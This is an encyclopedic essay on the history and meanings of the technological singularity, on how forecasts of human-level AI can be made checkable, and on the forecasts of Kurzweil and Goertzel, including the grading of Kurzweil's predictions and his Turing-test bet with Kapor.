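# The technological singularity and the record of forecasts of human-level machine intelligence

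## What the technological singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and people can no longer foresee what changes will follow. Writers disagree about which part of this is essential. Some mean the arrival of minds far better than any human mind, some mean a runaway process in which machines keep designing better machines, and others mean only that technology will change faster than people can follow. The idea took shape among mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s and reached a wider public through science fiction. Much of its present fame is due to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted when it would happen. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence", has theorised about it since the 1990s.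 The psychologist Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore have both doubted that it will happen, though believers often cite Moore's observation about the growth of computing power as evidence for it.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops having a finite, well-behaved value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values and no longer describe what happens. Applied to history, the word is a metaphor, and authors have used it to mean different things.

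### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological progress is in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of the mathematician, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The only record of the conversation is that one sentence, which follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of them chose the word, and the sentence does not mention computers or artificial minds.

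In the same memoir, Ulam reports that von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, mostly came true. But another catastrophe, which von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war, did not happen.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea. In a report on early neural networks, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965) gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual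 activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected it before the year 2000. Good never used the word "singularity", as Singularity Weblog notes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*.

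Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his recollection that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in *Omni* magazine, which he later listed in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. He wrote in *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As part of his evidence, he said that novelists could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless they included a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

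Vinge set out the idea more fully ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge argued that such intelligence would bring a sharp break from the history of life. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests each solution in the world. People can simulate "what if" situations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, minds that could run such simulations at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals.

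Vinge also distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who, he thought, probably had in mind ordinary progress carried very far. Vinge considered a superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought that without one there would only be a glut of technical riches. He described how the singularity might fail to happen. Growth in hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and no superhuman mind would emerge.

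### Three meanings under one word

The term spread so widely that Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), counted nine meanings in the literature. He sorted them into three main groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a horizon past which nobody can predict the future. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he split each meaning into a modest core claim and a strong one.

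**Accelerating change** is the meaning Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so people can't reliably judge how much change is coming by how much they have seen in their lifetimes. The strong claim adds that technological change follows curves, usually exponential, that are smooth enough to predict when a given technology will arrive.

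An exponential curve, however steep, has no singular point on it. Sandberg shows why with an equation from the economics of growth, in which X is the stock of knowledge, g is a positive constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially and stays finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as X grows, and X reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.02 a year. With φ = 1, the stock is about 2.5 after 45 years and 2.7 after 50. With φ = 2, it is 10 after 45 years, 50 after 49 years, and infinite at year 50.

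Some growth theorists choose equations that exclude that outcome because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks they reject such models too quickly. A model can describe growth well for a long time and break down only near the end, when a factor it omits takes over. The infinity is then a sign of an abrupt change of regime. Few people, if any, believe in literally infinite progress. Growth that needs physical resources is limited in any case, since even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of elapsed time.

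**An intelligence explosion** is Good's meaning. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers treats this as the core sense of the word and distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent. For example, suppose that machine designers double their own speed every two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, and the next six months, and the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years.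 Either explosion could happen without the other, and the laws of physics would keep both finite.

Vinge used his black hole to describe **a limit to prediction**. The core claim is that a future with greater-than-human minds will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that it is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could say what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, since a person would have to play at its level to know where it would move. But a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win, so the example supports only a weaker claim. On the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge whether people could understand such minds at all.

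The limit on prediction applies to the world after the singularity, so it is still possible to forecast when the singularity will come. Vinge (2010) kept to this position in notes for a talk. He thought that nobody had learned anything since 1993 about life after the singularity, but that questions about the run-up to it should be easier to answer.

The three core claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. An engineer who expects the price of computing to keep halving every two years until 2099, and who publishes a forecast for that year, accepts accelerating change but rejects the other two strong claims. She rejects an intelligence explosion because she expects prices to keep falling at the same rate even with clever machines, whereas an explosion would make them fall faster. She rejects the limit to prediction because she has described a world that she believes is decades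 beyond the first superhuman machine. Yudkowsky used the same extrapolation to 2099 to show that the strong claims contradict each other.

Some uses of the word fall outside these three. Sandberg's list includes one that is nearly the opposite of the popular sense, in which the singularity is the middle of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and begins to slow. Yudkowsky was dismissive of this sense because it only picks out a point on a curve, with no argument about what would follow.

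### Human level, AGI and superintelligence

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine able to do the range of mental work people do about as well as they do. The phrase doesn't specify which people. Chalmers sets the threshold at the average human and uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The gap between the two can be wide, so two forecasters who both write "human-level" may be predicting dates for different events. Chalmers also assumes, for simplicity, that one can rank people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and he admits that others might reject this assumption.

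Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and act across many unfamiliar fields, rather than one built for a single task. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, so it was superhuman at chess without being general. A machine could in principle be general and still fall short of people, if it learned many kinds of work but did all of them badly. In practice, most writers use "AGI" to mean human-level machine intelligence.

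Superintelligence is a much higher standard, which for Chalmers requires a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of better quality. He doubted that speed alone would be enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever reach a human insight.

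A singularity in Good's sense is the passage from the first of these levels to the last, and authors differ on how long it would take. Kurzweil, who sees the singularity as a later point on a long trend, predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045. Goertzel's *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) also treats them as separate events and argues that AI which repeatedly improves itself could lead from one to the other. But Goertzel expects a much shorter passage. In early 2024 he predicted both AGI and a singularity driven by superintelligent AGI within three to eight years.

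Much press coverage drops the distinction and uses "singularity" for the moment when machines pass people. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article that attributes the term to Kurzweil and explains it as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as humankind. Kurzweil himself dates that moment to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. Executives have since used the word even more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but also described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description matches the accelerating-change meaning of the term, and someone who uses Good's meaning could accept it and still deny that a singularity has begun.

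### What makes a forecast checkable

Readers can check a forecast against events only if it gives a date and defines the event it predicts. A probability shows how confident the forecaster is, and the forecast must include any condition it depends on from the start.

A forecast of "within thirty years" points to a later date each time someone repeats it. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he restated his own forecast with dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast horizon, the number of years between a forecast and the date it names, is 37 years for the later limit. He did not give a probability for "surprised" or a test for "greater than human intelligence."

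A probability shows how confident a forecaster is, which a plain "will happen" does not. Readers can also check a forecaster's record, because about seven of every ten forecasts made at 70 percent should come true. A single forecast is much weaker evidence, since an event given a 30 percent chance may well happen. Many forecasters give only a median, the date by which they think there is an even chance that the event will have happened. For a group, the median is the middle answer.

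A forecast may apply only if funding continues or no major war breaks out. If the condition fails, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong. Such conditions need limits, because a loose enough one would excuse every miss. Chalmers recognized this problem when he argued that superintelligence would come "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He refused to define a defeater as anything that might prevent a singularity, because that would make his claim almost trivially true.

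His opening premise makes a good specimen for repair: "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)", where AI means a machine of at least human level. No event could refute that sentence as it stands. Chalmers mended part of it himself. He took "before long" to mean within centuries, proposed to judge intelligence by behaviour alone, and put his own confidence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. A fully checkable version might read:

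> By 31 December 2099, a single computer system will do at least as well as the median adult on every part of a test of reading, arithmetic, planning and learning unfamiliar tasks. An independent panel will write the test in advance and apply the same rules to people and machines. The forecast has a probability of 60 percent. It is void if a war or a worldwide ban halts AI research for more than ten years before that date.

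The test, the ten years and the exact 60 percent are illustrative. Chalmers gave his "over one-half" estimate without a condition, and adding one should raise the figure because it rules out some of the futures in which the machine never arrives. The precision also has a drawback, since the forecast would count as correct even if a machine passed every part of the test but could not hold an ordinary job.

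## Kurzweil's forecast from computing trends

Ray Kurzweil dates human-level AI and the singularity by extending a trend in the price of computing. Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for blind people and of speech recognition systems, concluded around 1980 that most inventions fail because they reach the market too early or too late. He began collecting figures on technology to time his own projects. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) recalls that he hoped only for some guidance but found that the price and capacity of computers followed remarkably exact exponential curves.

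### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains these curves with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the pace of technological change grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and gives two reasons why it speeds up. First, people use each generation of tools to build the next, as engineers use computers to design faster computers. Second, as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises. He thought the overall rate of progress was doubling about every ten years, and expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace.

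Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He took 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, on a scale where steady exponential growth gives a straight line. The points curved upwards because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000. Moore's law covers only the last part of this history, because the integrated circuit was the fifth technology on the chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

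Kurzweil also offers a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the stock of knowledge about building computers, and N the amount people spend on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total computing power people buy, which is N times V. With k as a constant, this gives

W′(t) = k · N(t) · W(t)

If spending stays constant, knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, from N₀ at a rate n, the solution is an exponential inside another exponential:

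W(t) = W(0) · exp[(kN₀/n) · (e^(nt) − 1)]

Like a simple exponential, this stays finite at every date, as Kurzweil accepts. The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This curve doubles about every 14 months in 2000 and about every eight months by 2045. The model assumes that a given amount of spending on computing increases knowledge by the same percentage, no matter how much engineers already know. If improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, growth will be slower than the formula predicts.

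### How 2029 and 2045 come out

To turn the price trend into a date for AI, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he considered a high estimate. For *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he compared several estimates and settled on 10^16. With about 10^10 people alive, all human brains together would perform 10^26 calculations per second.

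In the 2005 book, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by around 2020. He thought human-level AI would also need the right software. He expected researchers to have a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer to pass a Turing test by 2029. In that test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges converse by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The 2029 date therefore combines a calculated date for hardware with a much looser estimate for software.

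The date of 2045 depends on the amount of computing that people manufacture in a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing by 2030, which is a billion purchases of $1,000. In the early 2030s each purchase would buy at least 10^17 calculations per second, and by the mid-2040s it would buy 10^26:

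- early 2030s: 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26, equal to all living human brains
- mid-2040s: 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35, a billion times all living human brains

Kurzweil judged that the events of the early 2030s would not expand human intelligence deeply enough to count as a singularity, so he chose 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. That threshold accounts for much of the gap between his two dates. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines that matched the whole of humanity would not already be disruptive. Ben Goertzel, who expects AGI to improve itself quickly, thinks 2045 is too late.

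Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a large factor. In his 2005 book, he suggested that copying a particular person's mind into a computer might take 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times his figure for human intelligence in general. But because computing grows exponentially in his forecast, even a large error moves the dates by only a few years. Between 2020 and 2045, $1,000 goes from buying 10^16 calculations per second to buying 10^26, an average tenfold increase every two and a half years. The table shows what happens if the true figure is higher and every later step waits for the hardware.

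| Calculations per second in one brain | $1,000 buys one brain's worth | Human-level AI | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 (Kurzweil's figure) | 2020 | 2029 | 2045 |
| 10^17 (ten times higher) | 2022–23 | 2031–32 | 2047–48 |
| 10^19 (a thousand times higher) | 2027–28 | 2036–37 | 2052–53 |

The middle column may overstate the delay. If researchers can develop the software while they wait for cheaper machines, the hardware would be ready before 2029 even with the thousandfold error. The curve from 2001 gives similar results. On that curve, a tenfold error delays the hardware by about three years and the singularity by about two years. A thousandfold error delays the hardware by about eight and a half years and the singularity by about six and a half.

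These delays are small only if computing becomes cheaper as fast as Kurzweil expected. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled only every two years, a tenfold error would cause a delay of almost seven years, and a thousandfold error a delay of twenty. Kurzweil's own figure of 10^17 for the early 2030s is far below the average path between 2020 and 2045. If that cautious figure were right, underestimating the brain's computing power tenfold would be enough to delay the hardware past 2029.

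There is some evidence that computing prices have fallen more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. In 1999 he predicted that an ordinary computer would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple desktop that cost more than $10,000, and found the desktop about a thousand times too slow. The comparison is rough and may be unfair to Kurzweil, because his projections from 2000 onwards assume a simple type of calculation used in neural networks, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. Allowing for that would reduce the shortfall to a factor of ten or twenty.

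### Objections and Kurzweil's replies

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, objects that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He thinks real growth is usually logistic, following an S-curve that rises steeply and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on, since a logistic curve at 1 percent of its ceiling is still within 1 percent of the matching exponential. Kurzweil expects growth to explode at the "knee" of the curve, but Modis thinks a quantity at that point can grow only about another hundredfold.

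Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-curve, and he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argues that engineers look for a replacement when a technology nears its limits. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they turned to transistors, and he counts at least four such changes in the history of computing. He also thinks the physical limits of computing are too distant to matter before 2045. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach them this century, but in 2010 he wrote that it would reach them late in the century.

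Four successful changes of technology are a reason to expect another, but they do not show that it will come on time. Kurzweil favoured carbon nanotube circuits as the next technology and predicted that they would be common by 2019. They were not, and chipmakers still used silicon. This failure does not refute his forecast, which concerns the price of computing rather than any particular material, but it does show that he could not reliably foresee what would keep the trend going.

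Critics also accuse him of choosing milestones that produce the acceleration he wants to explain. To show that the law applies to all of history, he points out that the first cells took billions of years to develop, major changes in the Cambrian period took tens of millions of years, and the World Wide Web spread within a few years. But people know more about recent events and divide them more finely, so a list of important events will cluster near the present even if the pace of change is steady. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that he just picked events to suit himself, but it does not remove the bias, because everyone who compiled a list was also looking back from the present.

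Kurzweil has also narrowed the law, from all technology in 2001 to information technologies in 2010. He complained in 2010 about people who cited the number of blades on a razor as a counterexample, and described shavers as "not (yet)" an information technology. A technology can thus come under the law once its progress becomes exponential, which makes it hard for critics to name an exception.

The most serious objection to the 2029 date concerns software. Kurzweil has always accepted that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that they would finish in time because brain-scan resolution and the amount of data were doubling every year, and working models followed soon after the data. The neuroscientist David Linden replies that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with understanding it. For example, the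 cost of reading a genome has fallen exponentially, while understanding of genetics has grown much more slowly. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a related objection, which he called the "complexity brake". AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never converts software progress into years, so his argument does not show that software will keep pace with hardware.

Events have since weakened both sides of this dispute. In 2001 Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling" route, but he also described another, in which engineers would train large neural networks to understand documents and then have them read all the world's literature. The developers of large language models have done something close to this without a detailed map of the brain. Slow progress in neuroscience is therefore a weaker reason to doubt 2029 than it seemed in 2005. But exponential growth in brain scanning,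 Kurzweil's main argument for the date, has contributed little to the progress that makes 2029 look plausible.

### How his predictions were graded

Kurzweil often cites his record as evidence that his method works. Most grading of his predictions concerns *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie reports that Kurzweil at first claimed to have made 108 predictions for 2009, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. In his full review in October 2010, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions in the same book and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups made up 86 percent of the total. This figure became well known, and in *Futurist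 predictions* Luu quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeating it.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers from online forums graded statements in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, giving 531 verdicts in all. Armstrong gave the predictions until 2011 to come true and told the volunteers not to mark them down for being obvious. He also told them to give no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous wording, and to count a prediction as true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have gained by acting on it. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia chose which statements to grade and graded them more harshly.

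Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020). He recruited volunteers to grade 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned about 3,000 grades in total. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages, which add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
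|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong, nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Armstrong, Youtopia group | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Slashdot, on Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the disagreement about the 2009 predictions comes from how generously the graders read them. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded this as essentially correct, counting the printer on a person's desk and suggesting that each processor core could count as a computer. He also predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence for this included phones in shirt pockets and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. A volunteer who judged them by what a reader in 1999 would have expected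 could reasonably call both predictions false.

Kurzweil also allowed his predictions extra time. He had predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and he counted this as essentially correct because IBM planned to start such a machine in 2012. He thought a prediction made for a decade should not fail because it is a few years late. That is reasonable for a general picture of the future, but less so for Kurzweil, who studies trends to get the timing right. The score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. If one mistaken idea leads to four false statements, a grader could count four failures or only one.

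Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own accuracy. Many of the predictions were specific, so a success rate of 30 or 40 percent is much better than guesswork. But nobody graded another forecaster's predictions from 1999 by the same rules, so it is hard to say how good the record is.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 failed most clearly on virtual reality. Every volunteer grader rejected his claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. The graders gave the best marks to his predictions that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is usually right about what will happen but expects it too early. Human-level AI would come in 2039 if his predictions from 1999 run ten years late, or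 in 2059 if change takes twice as long as he expected.

It may be wrong to apply either delay to AI. One reader of the 2009 review noted in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation, for example, had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years, roughly when he said they would. This fits poorly with his theory, in which hardware is the predictable part, but it mildly supports his forecast of AI.

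### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet on his forecast against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a site where people stake money on long-term predictions. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000. Kapor bet that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

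Turing left many details of his test open, including how long the conversation should last. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out much stricter rules. Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with one computer and with three people the judges do not know, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
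- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A three-member committee will choose the judges and settle the details. Kurzweil and Kapor will each serve or appoint someone in their place, and together they will choose the third member. A full session has at least three rounds, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee still has to make that important decision. Even so, the bet meets most of the requirements for a checkable forecast.

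The bet is still open, and Kurzweil has not claimed victory on weaker evidence. In 2014 the organisers of a shorter Turing test announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 524 people who answered the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) together gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

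Kapor bet only that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that if a computer passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's view of the future would be "essentially correct", because he takes Kapor to believe that success is centuries away, if it is possible at all.

### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil has kept both dates. According to the publisher's description of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and that people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045.

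Kurzweil's expectations for 2029 and 2045 have changed more than the dates themselves. In 2005 he predicted that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as saying that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", a much higher standard if it includes physical work. His forecast for 2045 has become more modest. He used to say that merging with machines would multiply human intelligence a billionfold, but the description of the 2024 book gives the increase as millionfold. At the rate of growth in the 2005 book, computers would cover that thousandfold difference in seven and a half years, yet he has not moved the singularity to an earlier date.

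## Goertzel's account of how the singularity would come about

Ben Goertzel thinks the singularity will begin when people build a machine that understands its own design well enough to improve it. Unlike Kurzweil, who works from the price of computing and expects the software to follow, Goertzel works from a theory of what a mind is, which he has spent about thirty years trying to turn into a program. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), that he took the idea of superhuman machines from a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg, which he found in a second-hand shop as a boy. He later tried to write AI programs on a home computer with 16 kilobytes of memory. They did not work, and he concluded that people do not solve problems the way they think they do.

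### Mind as a network of patterns

Goertzel calls his theory the psynet model, from "psy" for mind and "net" for network. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) describes a mind as a large collection of small processes, or "actors", that can create, change and destroy one another. Many of them recognise patterns in the world or in other actors. When one actor becomes active, it passes some of its activity to related ones. In some groups, the actors keep regenerating one another, and Goertzel thinks people experience these self-sustaining groups as thoughts and feelings.

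The network is organized in two ways at once. General ideas sit above specific ones, as "bird" sits above "robin", and ideas also connect by association, as "bird" connects with "nest". Goertzel compares it to a library catalogue that keeps rearranging itself.

Forgetting is essential to the theory, because no real mind can store everything it encounters. A mind that has seen many birds in flight can keep the generalisation that birds fly and discard most of the memories behind it. Reasoning makes up for the loss, so if the mind also believes that flying objects can fall, it can conclude that birds can fall, even if it remembers no falling bird. The self is another pattern, which forms when some actors recognise the mind as a whole. Goertzel thinks this happens much more easily among other minds, because they supply language, comparison and criticism.

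This description does not mention neurons, so a computer could have a mind if its program produced the same organisation. Goertzel drew the theory partly from the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that ideas spread and affect related ideas, and partly from introspection, which he knew could mislead him. The theory is hard to test because it lists what a mind needs but not how much of each ingredient is enough. When a program built on it fails, a defender of the theory can blame the program.

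### General intelligence and narrow AI

When Goertzel began work on Webmind, he defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". The definition concerns only behaviour, so a machine can meet it without resembling a person. His colleague Pei Wang added that an intelligent system has to cope with deadlines and with too little knowledge and computing power, a condition that rules out some impractical designs.

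Most AI programs of the time worked in a single field. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a road map that Goertzel helped to write, gives the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to use its technology in insurance. The paper compares this to performing brain surgery on a person each time a new kind of task comes up. Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a system that people could teach instead, and they arranged their milestones to follow a child's development from birth to adulthood.

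Goertzel (2007), in an article for a Terasem journal, prefers the word "general" to "human-level". He says that "human-level" sets the goal too low, since people are probably not very intelligent compared with all possible minds. He also finds the phrase unclear for a machine that thinks very differently from people. A program might prove theorems better than any mathematician but understand jokes worse than a child, so no single level would describe it.

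Goertzel believed that researchers were unlikely to reach general intelligence by perfecting separate abilities and joining them later. For example, the best design for a standalone language program may not be the best design for the language part of a whole mind. Few people in the field were trying to build general intelligence. Goertzel quotes a rough estimate by the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, who removed 80 percent of the remaining researchers at each of four steps: those who did not believe in general intelligence, those who thought it impossible or very distant, those who worked on specialised projects anyway, and those with the wrong theory. This leaves about one researcher in 600.

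### From Webmind to Hyperon

In 2001 Goertzel took seriously the objection that people might be able to make a mind only by copying the brain or repeating evolution. He thought that neuroscientists knew too little to copy the brain and that no computer could rerun evolution. His alternative was to write software that combined several methods on a common foundation, and to look for abilities that emerged as the methods interacted.

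Webmind was Goertzel's first large attempt. From 1997 a company of the same name developed it with a team of up to 50 people on four continents. They meant the first version to hold conversations in simple English, learn what its users wanted to know, predict financial and economic data from figures and news, and adjust its own settings. They planned for later versions to prove theorems and eventually rewrite their own code. The company collapsed in March 2001, before the team had finished.

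Goertzel and some colleagues then started Novamente, a smaller successor. They wanted it to control characters in virtual worlds and learn from the characters' experiences. In 2008 they released part of the code as OpenCog, an open-source framework that let other researchers try their own methods with a shared store of knowledge. The current system is Hyperon. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe it in *OpenCog Hyperon* as a mostly new design based on principles similar to OpenCog's, and they intend it to reach human-level intelligence and go beyond it.

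Hyperon's main parts correspond closely to the psynet model. Goertzel, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026), lists them:

- Atomspace is a network that stores facts, procedures and the relations between them.
- MeTTa is a programming language for working on that network.
- Probabilistic Logic Networks draw conclusions from uncertain information.
- Economic Attention Networks decide which parts of the system get computing time.
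- Evolutionary programs generate new ideas by varying and selecting old ones.

If someone asked such a system why a houseplant died, a language model could supply general facts about the species, and the logic engine could compare them with a record of how often the owner watered the plant. The attention system would then give more computing time to the more likely explanations. Goertzel thinks these methods will make up for one another's weaknesses. He admits that the design has many parts and that the large gain in intelligence should come only when all of them work together. Investors and outside researchers therefore have little to judge it by until then, and none of the four systems so far has reached human level.

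### What Goertzel took from Kurzweil, and his answer to McDermott

In 2006 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Goertzel replied in the same journal a year later with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He thought Kurzweil had done an excellent job of working out one plausible future, in which researchers scan human brains, run copies of them on computers, study the copies, and use what they learn to build AI that improves itself.

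Goertzel was less confident than Kurzweil. According to Proulx's (2007) summary of the paper, he wanted Kurzweil to give margins of error with his dates, because people tend to be too sure of their predictions. He preferred to describe several possible futures, including steady progress without a sudden break, a dead end for AI research, and various singularities, from a hostile "Skynet" to an AI that acts as a steward during the change.

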